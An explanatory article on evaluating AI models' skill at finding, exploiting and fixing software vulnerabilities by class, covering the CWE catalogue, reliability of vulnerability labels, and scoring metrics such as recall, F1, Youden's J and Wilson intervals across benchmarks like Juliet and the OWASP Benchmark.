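# How AI models' skill differs between classes of software vulnerability, and what that means for judging cyber risk

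## What does it mean to measure a model's skill by vulnerability class?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find security flaws in software, write code to exploit them, and fix them. Their skill varies with the kind of flaw. A model may easily detect that a program writes past the end of a block of memory but miss that a shop's website lets one customer open another customer's invoices. Measuring skill by vulnerability class means grouping the flaws in a test by the type of mistake that caused them and reporting a score for each type. A class profile is the set of these scores for one model on one task.

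AI developers and government institutes test models' hacking ability partly to judge how much the models would help an attacker. Many of the terms used in these tests have different meanings, even though they sound interchangeable.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, CVEs and exploits

A hypothetical program prints name badges for a conference. It reserves room for 40 characters and copies in whatever name a visitor types, without checking the length. The missing length check is a weakness, a type of mistake that occurs in many unrelated programs. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers and arranges these types. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability.

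A vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular program that an outsider can use to do harm. Suppose version 2 of the badge program takes names from a public sign-up page, so a stranger can crash the printer from home. The missing check is then a vulnerability. If the program ran only on the organiser's laptop, with names the organiser typed, the same missing check would still be a weakness, but it might never hurt anyone.

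Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list of disclosed flaws. When someone reports a vulnerability, an organisation that partners with the CVE Program can give it an identifier of the form CVE-2014-12345. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the identifier lets people in different places share information about a flaw and know that they mean the same one. MITRE's *About CVE Records* says that each record holds the identifier, a brief description and any relevant references. In everyday speech "a CVE" means the flaw itself, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* notes. A zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, has no CVE record yet.

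An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here, it would be a name several hundred letters long that a prankster submits on the morning of the conference to stop the badges from printing.

### Four broad classes

Memory safety flaws occur mostly in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand. A mistake can make the program read or write outside the block it reserved, as in the badge printer, or keep using a block it has already given back. Developers built operating systems, web browsers and core system utilities in these languages, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, an account of tests at the AI company Anthropic.

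Injection flaws arise when a program puts an outsider's text into a command without preventing that text from acting as part of the command. In the best-known case, SQL injection, MITRE describes a program that reads input, fails to check it properly, inserts it into a database query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it. MITRE's *CWE-77* describes the same mistake for commands in general.

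Access control determines what each user may see or change. A flaw in it lets someone act beyond their permissions, as in the invoice example. The programmer may have written the permission check incorrectly or left it out. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that broken access control ranks first on the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a software security foundation.

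Logic bugs break a program's own rules, often without any outward sign of trouble. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes these rules, such as "every voter can only vote once", from rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety. Programmers call a program's own rules invariants, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) stresses that they are usually implicit.

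The boundaries between these classes are loose. A login page that lets strangers in without a password has an access control flaw, but it also breaks one of the program's own rules, and Carlini and colleagues classify login bypasses as logic bugs. They also consider SQL injection similar in spirit to memory corruption. MITRE discourages the popular term "business logic" in its catalogue. So two studies that report a score for "logic bugs" may have counted different things. How reliably anyone can sort flaws into classes is a separate question.

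### Four tasks

The same vulnerability can appear in four different tests. In a recognition test, the evaluator gives the model a piece of code, often a single function, and asks whether it contains a flaw. In a search test, the model gets a whole program, perhaps thousands of files, and has to work out where to look. In an exploitation test, the model gets a flaw and has to write working code that exploits it. In a repair test, it has to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

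Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. Searching a project adds difficulties that a single function cannot pose. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) lists failure to follow data across functions, files or modules among the causes of error. A model that recognises every missing length check in the code it is shown may also never open the file that contains one. Skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them can differ even more. Carlini and colleagues recall that Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, that model's success rate at developing exploits by itself was close to zero. Its successor Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month after that description, regularly produced working exploits.

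A model's profile of skill by vulnerability class applies only to the task on which it was measured. *CVE-Factory* (2026), for example, reports that across ten models the rate of successful repair ranged from 10.8% for code injection to 46.6% for operating system command injection. These figures don't show whether the same models could have found either kind of flaw unaided. The results also depend heavily on how broadly the classes are defined. Both of these flaws are types of injection, so a single injection class would hide the difference between them.

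### Static analysis, fuzzing and oracles

Long before language models, programmers had two main ways to look for flaws automatically. The first, static analysis, examines code without running it. A static analyser might search for every place where a program copies text into a fixed-size space, then flag those with no length check before the copy. The result is a list of possible flaws that someone has to check.

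Fuzzing instead runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. A fuzzer testing the badge program would try short names, empty names, names full of odd symbols and names ten thousand letters long. It doesn't need any information about what a badge is. Language models can use both methods. In the tests that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model reads the source code, guesses what might be wrong, and then runs the program to check.

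Anyone who runs a program to look for bugs needs a bug oracle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of browser security, defines this as a yes-or-no test of whether a particular execution exposed a bug.

The simplest oracle is a crash. When a memory error corrupts an address and the program then tries to use it, the operating system will usually shut the program down, and the fuzzer only has to detect the shutdown. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains why this catches many memory errors but not all of them. If an overflow happens to replace one valid address with another, the program runs to the end and gives a wrong result, and the fuzzer records nothing.

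Sanitizers close much of this gap. A sanitizer is a set of extra checks that the developer compiles into the program. When a check detects an error, it deliberately crashes the program and prints details of where the error occurred (*Hyperfuzzing*, 2023). AddressSanitizer, the best known, covers buffer overflows and use of memory after its release. Other sanitizers cover other errors, and *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) observes that each type of bug needs its own sanitizer.

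The resulting check is very strong for memory safety. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. A crash confirms that a bug exists, but not that an attacker could do anything useful with it.

This kind of check misses most logic bugs. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives a harmless example from a library that searches text for patterns. The pattern matches either any character followed by "abb", or a lone "b". In the text "zabb", the correct first match is the whole word, but an older version of the library returned only the final "b". The library didn't crash or do anything else that an operating system or a memory checker would detect, so only someone who already knew the right answer could see that this one was wrong. Access control flaws are often similar. For example, a server may send an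 invoice to the wrong customer without producing any error.

One remedy is for the developer to write the rule into the program, for example by adding a statement that crashes it whenever a voter's ballot count exceeds one. A fuzzer can then detect the bug by the crash. But the developer has to think of the rule first, and every program has its own rules. The other common remedy is comparison. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes the differential oracle, which runs two programs built to the same specification on the same input. If their outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong.

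Anthropic's researchers used this sort of comparison to grade models on logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they gave a model a program's source code from before a bug fix and withheld the fix. They counted the bug as rediscovered if the model submitted an input on which the fixed and unfixed versions behaved differently. They also had to assume that a model whose input worked had understood which rule the program broke. Because this method requires the fix, it can score only bugs that somebody has already found and repaired. For a new logic bug, a person or another model has to decide what the program should have done.

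The availability of oracles therefore affects which bugs get confirmed. Carlini and colleagues give ease of verification as one of four reasons why the bugs in their report are mainly memory errors, and say that they cannot validate logic bugs with the same near-perfect reliability. A short list of confirmed logic bugs may mean that a model is bad at finding them, or that experts lacked the time to confirm more.

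### What a cyber risk evaluation decides

A cyber risk evaluation informs decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards, such as refusing certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open source developers, after tests in which the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Evaluators want to know a model's uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools available without it. Many developers have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to apply stronger safeguards.

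An overall score can hide the information needed for such a decision. The two models below and their scores are invented. Each score is the percentage of flaws the model finds in a search test with equal numbers of flaws from each class. The scores don't account for false alarms.

| Class | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 80% | 20% |
| Injection | 70% | 30% |
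| Access control | 30% | 70% |
| Logic bugs | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would call the models equally capable. But suppose both models search a web shop with 100 undiscovered flaws, made up of 30 injection flaws, 50 access control flaws and 20 logic bugs. If their scores carry over, model A finds 21 + 15 + 4 = 40 flaws and model B finds 9 + 35 + 16 = 60. In a video player written in C, with 90 memory errors and 10 logic bugs, model A would find 74 and model B 26. Which model is more worrying and which defenders to warn first both depend on what an attacker wants to break into.

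Attackers already have fuzzers, which are good at finding memory errors but poor at finding logic bugs, so they could have found some of model A's bugs without it. Model B might therefore provide more uplift, meaning it adds more to an attacker's abilities, even though the two models' averages are equal. But fuzzers miss some memory errors that models can find. Carlini and colleagues describe one in the video library FFmpeg that Mythos Preview found after fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years.

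The tie between the two models depends on the mix of test cases. An overall score is an average of the class scores, weighted by each class's share of the test cases. With four equal shares, both models score 50%. If their scores in each class stayed the same, but 70 of every 100 test cases were memory errors and the other three classes supplied ten each, model A would score 68% overall and model B 32%.

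## How are bugs sorted into classes, and how reliable are the labels?

A model's score on injection flaws depends on which flaws are classed as injection. Most studies use the classes in MITRE's CWE catalogue, whose entries range from very general to very specific. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026).

### From pillar to variant

The CWE catalogue has four main levels: pillar, class, base and variant. A vulnerability class in a study's results can correspond to an entry at any of these levels, not just the level named "class".

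SQL injection shows how the levels fit together. Its branch starts with the pillar CWE-707, "improper neutralization", which covers failures to make data safe before another part of the system uses it. The next level is the class CWE-74, injection, followed by a narrower class, CWE-943, for queries to any kind of data store. MITRE's *CWE-943* lists four base entries under that class, including SQL injection, CWE-89. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives the surname O'Reilly as an ordinary input that can cause trouble, because the apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. The lowest level is the variant CWE-564, the same mistake in programs that use Hibernate, a Java library for working with databases. The example in MITRE's *CWE-564* is a program that pastes the user's street name straight into an address query.

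MITRE distinguishes the levels by how many details an entry specifies, such as the behaviour, resource and technology. A class typically specifies one or two of these, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. MITRE asks people who label vulnerabilities to use a base or variant entry where one fits, but warns them not to force a bug into a narrow entry just to comply.

MITRE concedes that, even within this branch, one could argue for putting all query injection directly under CWE-74. It added CWE-943 to keep query languages separate from full programming languages. In October 2026 it renamed CWE-564, previously "SQL Injection: Hibernate". Hibernate translates queries from its own language, HQL, into SQL, so people may call the flaw SQL injection even though HQL is a distinct language.

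### Different views of the same catalogue

MITRE arranges its entries in several ways, which it calls views. The *Complete Weakness Hierarchy*, or View-1000, contains every weakness and groups them mainly by the behaviour that goes wrong. *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities*, or View-1003, is a deliberately incomplete version for vulnerability databases, with 130 weaknesses on two levels. The parent of SQL injection is CWE-943 in View-1000 but CWE-74 in View-1003.

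A weakness can also have several parents in the same view. The online guide Risk Based Prioritization traces CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials such as a password written into the program, to three pillars: access control, protection mechanisms and coding standards. Researchers who group flaws by pillar have to pick one of the three or count the flaw three times. MITRE (2025) describes another view that avoids this problem by sorting all entries into 22 groups that don't overlap.

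Another scheme, Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, dates from 2005 and is organised around concepts that developers already know. MITRE also reproduces it as a view. According to MITRE's *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, the scheme focuses on weaknesses that source code analysis tools can detect, whereas View-1000 mostly disregards how flaws are detected. This difference matters most for logic bugs. A scheme built around flaws that these tools can detect suits a test of static analysers, but it may leave little room for bugs that a language model could find and an analyser could not.

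The choice of view also affects MITRE's best-known ranking, the Top 25. To score each weakness, MITRE rescales its frequency among CVE records and its average severity to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the two, and multiplies the result by 100. The current list, MITRE's *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), draws on 39,080 CVE records. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors' browsers, ranked first. SQL injection ranked second, missing authorization fourth, and out-of-bounds write, the badge printer's flaw, fifth.

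Before 2025, MITRE replaced any label missing from View-1003 with its closest ancestor in that view, or dropped the label if it had none. In 2025 it counted the labels as given. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), this change probably pushed CWE-269, improper privilege management, out of the Top 25. CWE-269 had 219 CVEs under its own number but would have had 633 with its more specific children included.

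### One bug, several fair labels

An analyst could accurately give the badge printer's flaw any of three labels. The missing length check is improper input validation (CWE-20), and the resulting overflow is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) point out in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* that CWE-787 belongs to the broader CWE-119, which covers buffer errors in general.

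Real records contain similar mixtures. The GCVE vulnerability database lists CVE-2018-19952, a flaw in QNAP's Music Station software. The description calls it SQL injection, but its three labels are CWE-20, CWE-943 and CWE-80 (a form of cross-site scripting). A search for CWE-89, the label for SQL injection, would miss it.

Choosing a label is harder when one mistake causes another. The badge program might multiply the number of guests by the size of a badge to work out how much memory it needs. If the result is too large for the program to store, it wraps around to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. MITRE calls this a chain, in which the faulty multiplication (CWE-190) is the primary weakness and the buffer overflow (CWE-120) is the resultant one. This pair is so common that it has its own number, CWE-680.

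CVE labels are supposed to identify the root cause, so the label should be based on the multiplication. But a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer would detect the resulting buffer overflow. A model that reported "buffer overflow" would have found a real bug but could still lose the point awarded for naming the correct class.

Some flaws have no single root cause. MITRE calls a weakness a composite if it arises only when several others are present at once. For example, an attacker may be able to trick a program into following a link to the wrong file only if the file's name is predictable, the permissions are too loose and the timing gives the attacker an opening. Fixing any one of these removes or sharply reduces the risk.

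### Who assigns the labels, and how often they are in doubt

The first label usually comes from the organisation that publishes the CVE record, known as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is often the software's maker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds labels to some records after publication. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, add their own. MITRE considers CNAs best placed to choose the label because they are closest to the product. CNAs supplied a label for 67% of the records behind the 2025 Top 25, up from 53% a year earlier.

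Their choices now matter more because NIST labels fewer CVEs itself. Dixit and colleagues report that NIST used to label nearly every CVE but, since 15 April 2026, has labeled only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws that affect US government or other critical software.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that a scan of all 39,080 records for the 2025 list flagged 9,468 (24%) as having doubtful labels. Some labels were too abstract or commonly misused, and others didn't match a keyword search of the description. Some flagged labels may have been correct, because MITRE admits that its keyword list is imperfect, and it doesn't publish how many labels turned out to be wrong. When it asked the 281 CNAs responsible to check the flagged records, they confirmed or corrected only 2,459. MITRE reviewed some of the others itself and found that one prolific CNA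 often entered both a specific weakness and its more general parent, which inflated the counts for the parents.

Vague labels are becoming less common among MITRE's Top 25 weaknesses. MITRE discourages the use of some entries, mostly because they are too abstract, and these fell from 10.19% of the Top 25's labels in 2024 to 5.42% in 2025. About 79% of the Top 25's labels used entries that MITRE allows without special review, compared with only about 62% for the weaknesses ranked 26th to 40th (MITRE, 2025).

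NVD analysts enter a placeholder instead of a specific CWE label when they can't determine the weakness or when it has no match in View-1003. Dixit and colleagues kept only records with a specific label, a severity score and a usable English description. Of the 2024 records, 94.4% met all these conditions, compared with 85.9% for 2022, so at most 5.6% of the 2024 records and 14.1% of the 2022 records lacked a specific label.

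They then trained a small language model to predict the label from the description alone. On 36,325 CVEs from 2024, its prediction matched the NVD's label 70.9% of the time. It almost always matched for common, easily named flaws such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection, but on 3,023 CVEs with less common labels it matched only 7.0% of the time. A mismatch doesn't prove the label is wrong, because the description may omit the cause and the model had seen few examples of rare weaknesses. None of these figures measures how often two experts would independently choose the same label.

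### Can models name the flaw they detect?

Studies that ask a model to name the CWE entry usually count only an exact match as correct. *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?* (Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 900 pieces of C and C++ code from open-source projects, 100 for each of eight weaknesses and 100 with no known flaw. The models had to choose one of the eight labels or answer that there was no vulnerability.

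| Model | Flawed code flagged | Safe code wrongly flagged | Correct CWE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97.4% | 75% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.9% | 72% | 16.2% |
| Codestral | 83.2% | 58% | 16.9% |

The models also flagged most of the safe code, so their high detection rates overstate their skill. Their labels were barely better than chance. A program that gave every flawed example the same label would be right for 12.5% of them.

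But the list of labels made exact matching especially harsh, because it included CWE-119 alongside two of its more specific descendants, CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). It also included the very broad CWE-20. Llama strongly favoured CWE-20 and CWE-119, and no model ever chose CWE-787. When a model answered CWE-119 for an out-of-bounds write, Lopes and colleagues counted the answer as wrong, though it was true. They suspect that Llama favoured those two labels partly because they came first in the list. They also acknowledge that some of the original labels may be inaccurate.

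### Giving partial credit

One alternative is family matching, which accepts any answer from the same branch of the catalogue. Another is to make the penalty depend on the size and direction of the error. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, do this with a measure called ALPHA. They count the steps between the model's answer and the true label along the links between CWE parents and children, then multiply by a weight:

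penalty = number of steps × weight

An answer that is too general has a weight of 2.0, because it gives a programmer little to act on. A sideways error, meaning an answer on a different branch, has a weight of 1.8. An answer that is too specific has a weight from 1.1, when the true label has many levels beneath it, to 1.8, when it has none. An answer that isn't a weakness in the catalogue counts as seven steps with a weight of 2.5.

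The table below shows how these rules apply to a flaw whose true label is CWE-89, using the branch described earlier. In this example, the family is CWE-74 and everything below it.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Family match | ALPHA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-89, SQL injection | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| CWE-564, the Hibernate variant | No | Yes | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| CWE-943, data query injection | No | Yes | 1 × 2.0 = 2.0 |
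| CWE-90, injection into a directory query | No | Yes | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 |
| CWE-707, the pillar | No | No | 3 × 2.0 = 6.0 |
| A number that isn't in the catalogue | No | No | 7 × 2.5 = 17.5 |

Overgeneral answers have the highest penalty weight, but naming the parent of the correct class is still penalized less than naming a sibling, because a sibling is always two steps away, up to the shared parent and down again.

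Adnan and Kuhn tested seven open models and two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on two sets of Python functions. SVEN's 342 functions all have base-level labels, while SecurityEval's 121 functions have labels from all four levels. ALPHA is defined as an average, but the published scores are in the hundreds and thousands, so they appear to be totals. Dividing them by the number of functions gives the averages below. The last column shows how often a model gave the same label in all three runs.

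| Model or tool | SVEN | SecurityEval | Same label in all runs (SVEN / SecurityEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.7 | 5.1 | 82% / 62% |
| Phi4-14B | 1.9 | 6.6 | 67% / 35% |
| Devstral-24B | 2.0 | 4.8 | 73% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.2 | 7.6 | 72% / 21% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.4 | 7.1 | 51% / 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 9.6 | 64% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 7.5 | 10.2 | 24% / 8% |
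| Semgrep | 10.7 | 10.8 | Run once |
| CodeQL | 17.5 | 10.4 | Run once |

The analysers scored poorly mainly because they gave no label for more than half of the functions. When CodeQL reported something, the correct label was among its answers 72.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Semgrep. CodeQL's average on SVEN is almost exactly the penalty for an unusable answer, which suggests that a missing label receives the same penalty as an invented one. Every function in the test had a weakness, so the test did not penalise false alarms like those Lopes and colleagues found. Adnan and Kuhn chose the scoring weights by judgement. All seven models are also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

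### What exact and family matching hide

Exact matching gives no credit for partial understanding. A model that labels an out-of-bounds write as a general buffer error scores zero, just like one that labels it as SQL injection. Some apparent errors may also occur because a CNA chose one of several accurate labels and the model chose another.

Family matching can give credit for vague answers. In the test by Lopes and colleagues, a program that always answered CWE-119, without examining any code, would be right for 100 of the 800 flawed examples under exact matching and 300 (37.5%) if the whole buffer family counted. A family score can also hide differences in skill, like those between the two kinds of injection in *CVE-Factory*.

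A model's score on a family of bugs also depends on which bugs researchers put in that family. One study might count hard-coded passwords as access control flaws, while another puts them under coding standards. The two studies could then report different access control scores for the same model, even if it gave identical answers in both.

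## How do the tests built for static analysers score each class?

Once every test case has a class label, an evaluator needs a way to turn a model's answers into a score. The makers of static analysers faced this problem years before language models could read code, and people who test language models have adopted both their test suites and their scoring methods.

### Where the tests came from

NIST's Software Assurance Metrics and Tool Evaluation (SAMATE) project held the first Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) in 2008. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) describes it as an effort to enable research on large test sets and to speed the improvement and adoption of tools. NIST gives toolmakers a set of programs, the toolmakers run their tools and send back the output, and NIST's analysts check it. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues,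 2023) covers the sixth exposition and warns readers not to use the results to rank tools.

The first exposition used ordinary open-source programs, and nobody knew where all the flaws were, so an analyst could check whether a warning was right but could not count the flaws a tool had missed. Later expositions added pairs of releases, an older one with published CVEs and a newer one that fixes some or all of them.

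The fourth exposition added Juliet, a suite from the Center for Assured Software at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its first version held about 60,000 small artificial programs covering 177 CWE entries. According to the center's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for Java*, a typical test case contains one deliberately flawed piece of code and one or more sound pieces that do a similar job.

Each Juliet case has a known weakness, so users could score tools class by class. The NSA centre ran nine tools on the suite, and *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015) notes that the tools ranked differently on precision and recall from one weakness to another. In the sixth SATE, tools' results also varied by class on an old version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. On average, the tools found 10% of the buffer errors, 24% of the pointer errors and 38% of the initialization errors.

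Those tools ran in 2018 and 2019, so the figures are dated, but they still show how much an average depends on which tools it includes. Delaitre and colleagues left a tool out of a class's average if it found nothing in that class. Five tools found calculation errors in Wireshark, and on average each found 20% of the 12 in the program. Three more tools found other bugs in Wireshark but no calculation errors. Including them would lower the average to 12.5%.

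The OWASP Benchmark dates from 2015 and is a set of small Java web programs. Each contains either a real vulnerability or a decoy that resembles one. OWASP started with 20,983 cases, then cut them to fewer than 3,000 in version 1.2 so that tools that attack a running website could test them all.

### What each score rewards

Every answer in these tests has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable sample that the tool flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe sample that the tool flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag.

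The table below defines the usual scores. Its last two columns show how two worthless tools score on a test made of pairs, each with a vulnerable and a safe version of the same code. One tool flags everything, and the other flips a coin for each sample.

| Score | Definition | Flags everything | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 100% | 50% |
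| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 67% | 50% |
| Youden's J | Recall − false positive rate | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination rate or pair correctness | Pairs with both versions judged correctly ÷ all pairs | 0% | 25% |

A tool can increase its recall by flagging more code, even without evidence of a flaw. Precision is closer to what a programmer cares about, because it is the share of warnings that point to real flaws. But it depends on how common flaws are in the test. Suppose a tool has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples, its precision is 94%. Among 10,000 functions of which 300 are vulnerable, it would flag 240 vulnerable functions and 485 safe ones, for a precision of 33%.

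F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Its formula doesn't include true negatives, so a tool gets no direct credit for leaving safe code alone. The Center for Assured Software's *CAS Static Analysis Tool Study Overview* illustrates this with the example of a tool that works like grep, a program that searches text for a given string. That tool has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

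Youden's J comes from medicine, where it summarises how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. It is zero for a tool that flags safe and vulnerable code equally often, and negative for one that flags safe code more often. OWASP multiplies it by 100 to get its Benchmark score, so a tool with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 93. J weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate equally. This overrates noisy tools, because most real code is safe, so an extra point of false positive rate produces far more warnings than an extra point of recall.

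OWASP's overall score is the plain average of the class scores. Microsoft calls this debatable, because a decision in a small class then counts for more than one in a large class.

A tool earns one point towards NIST's discrimination rate for each flaw it flags, unless it also flags the fixed code. One tool in the sixth SATE found 13 of the 75 bugs in Wireshark, a recall of 17%. It gave the same warning for six of them after the fix, which left seven points and a discrimination rate of 9%. Pair correctness applies the same rule to a language model's answers about code before and after a patch.

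### Near-perfect recall with almost no skill

An April 2026 study shows how far recall can mislead. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether each of the 2,740 cases in the OWASP Benchmark contained a vulnerability.

Of the 504 SQL injection cases, 272 were vulnerable and 232 were safe. The model flagged 270 of the vulnerable ones and 230 of the safe ones:

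recall = 270 ÷ 272 = 0.993

false positive rate = 230 ÷ 232 = 0.991

J = 0.993 − 0.991 ≈ 0.001

The model's false-positive rate was 0.991, so its J could not have exceeded 1 − 0.991 = 0.009 even if it had caught the two flaws it missed. Its F1 of 0.70 is misleadingly high, since a program that flagged all 504 cases would score the same.

Chen and colleagues published the counts for every class, which makes it possible to work out J for each:

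| Class | Cases | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 246 | 0.892 | 0.534 | 0.753 | 0.358 |
| Weak hashing | 236 | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.208 |
| Cross-site scripting | 455 | 0.882 | 0.766 | 0.697 | 0.117 |
| Insecure cookie | 67 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.083 |
| LDAP (directory) injection | 59 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.635 | 0.031 |
| Path traversal | 268 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.663 | 0.015 |
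| Weak randomness | 493 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.514 | 0.003 |
| SQL injection | 504 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.700 | 0.001 |
| Command injection | 251 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.000 |
| XPath (XML query) injection | 35 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| Trust boundary violation | 126 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.365 | −0.003 |
| All cases | 2,740 | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 | 0.067 |

SQL injection is the model's third-best class of the eleven by F1 but eighth by J. The model flagged only three of the 67 insecure cookie cases, all correctly, and that class ranks last by F1 but fourth by J.

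F1 can differ between classes even when the model behaves identically on them. The model flagged every case of command injection and XPath injection, yet its F1 was 0.67 for command injection and 0.60 for XPath injection, only because half the command injection cases are vulnerable, compared with 43% of the XPath cases. Comparing classes by F1 would therefore make this difference in the test look like a difference in skill.

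These numbers are weak evidence about stronger models, because Qwen3-8B is small and was instructed to answer in a fixed format without any reasoning. For any model, though, a recall figure for a class means very little without the false positive rate for the same class.

### How many cases a class needs

When a test is scored by class, each score rests on fewer examples. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, built a test from 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions covering 48 CWE entries. The largest class has 13 pairs. Insecure deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds stored objects from data that an attacker may have altered, has seven.

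The three models that Sun and Meng tested scored between 42.9% and 57.1% on that class. Each got three or four of the seven pairs right, so the best and worst models differed by one pair.

A Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much such a score could owe to luck. For k correct answers out of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it has:

centre = (k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

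With k = 3 and n = 7, the centre is 4.92 ÷ 10.84 = 0.454 and the half-width is 0.296. The interval runs from about 16% to 75%. A model that scores three out of seven could be bad at this class or rather good at it. The same success rate on more pairs would narrow the range considerably:

| Correct pairs | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 16% to 75% |
| 30 of 70 | 43% | 32% to 55% |
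| 300 of 700 | 43% | 39% to 47% |

Sun and Meng urge caution about their smaller groups. The earlier sixth SATE had the same problem. It had only 11 initialization errors in Wireshark, so each bug accounted for nine percentage points.

Estimating J takes even more cases, because it depends on two rates, each with its own uncertainty. Qwen3-8B's J of 0.083 on insecure cookies comes from three hits among 36 vulnerable cases and no false alarms among 31 safe ones. The 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 22% for recall and 0% to 11% for the false positive rate. These overlap, so the model may have no skill on insecure cookies, even though they are the fourth-best class in the table.

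The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten near-copies of one flaw provide less evidence than ten distinct flaws would, which matters a great deal for suites generated from templates.

### Artificial cases and real code

NIST wants test cases to have realistic code, known flaws, and enough comparable flaws for statistics. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* explains that the fifth SATE used three kinds of test case, and that each kind met two of the three criteria.

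| Kind of test case | Realistic code | Known flaws | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary large programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Programs with published CVEs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial programs such as Juliet | No | Yes | Yes |

Artificial programs have the most reliable labels because their makers inserted the flaws deliberately. They are also repetitive. Juliet repeats the same core flaw in dozens of variants, for example by placing it inside a loop or passing the data through another function. Its file names can also give away the answer because they begin with labels such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection", as Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt*. They also note that both Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are public and so have probably entered models' training data.

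Chen and colleagues removed such giveaways from Juliet's C and C++ cases, trained Qwen3-8B further on them, and retested it on OWASP's Java cases. After training on about 3,100 of Juliet's simplest cases, the model's false positive rate rose from 0.763 to 0.866. After about 70,700 cases, which added the more elaborate variants, it reached 1.000, meaning the model flagged every safe program. F1 went from 0.653 to 0.688 and then 0.681, so judged by that score alone, the training appeared to have helped slightly.

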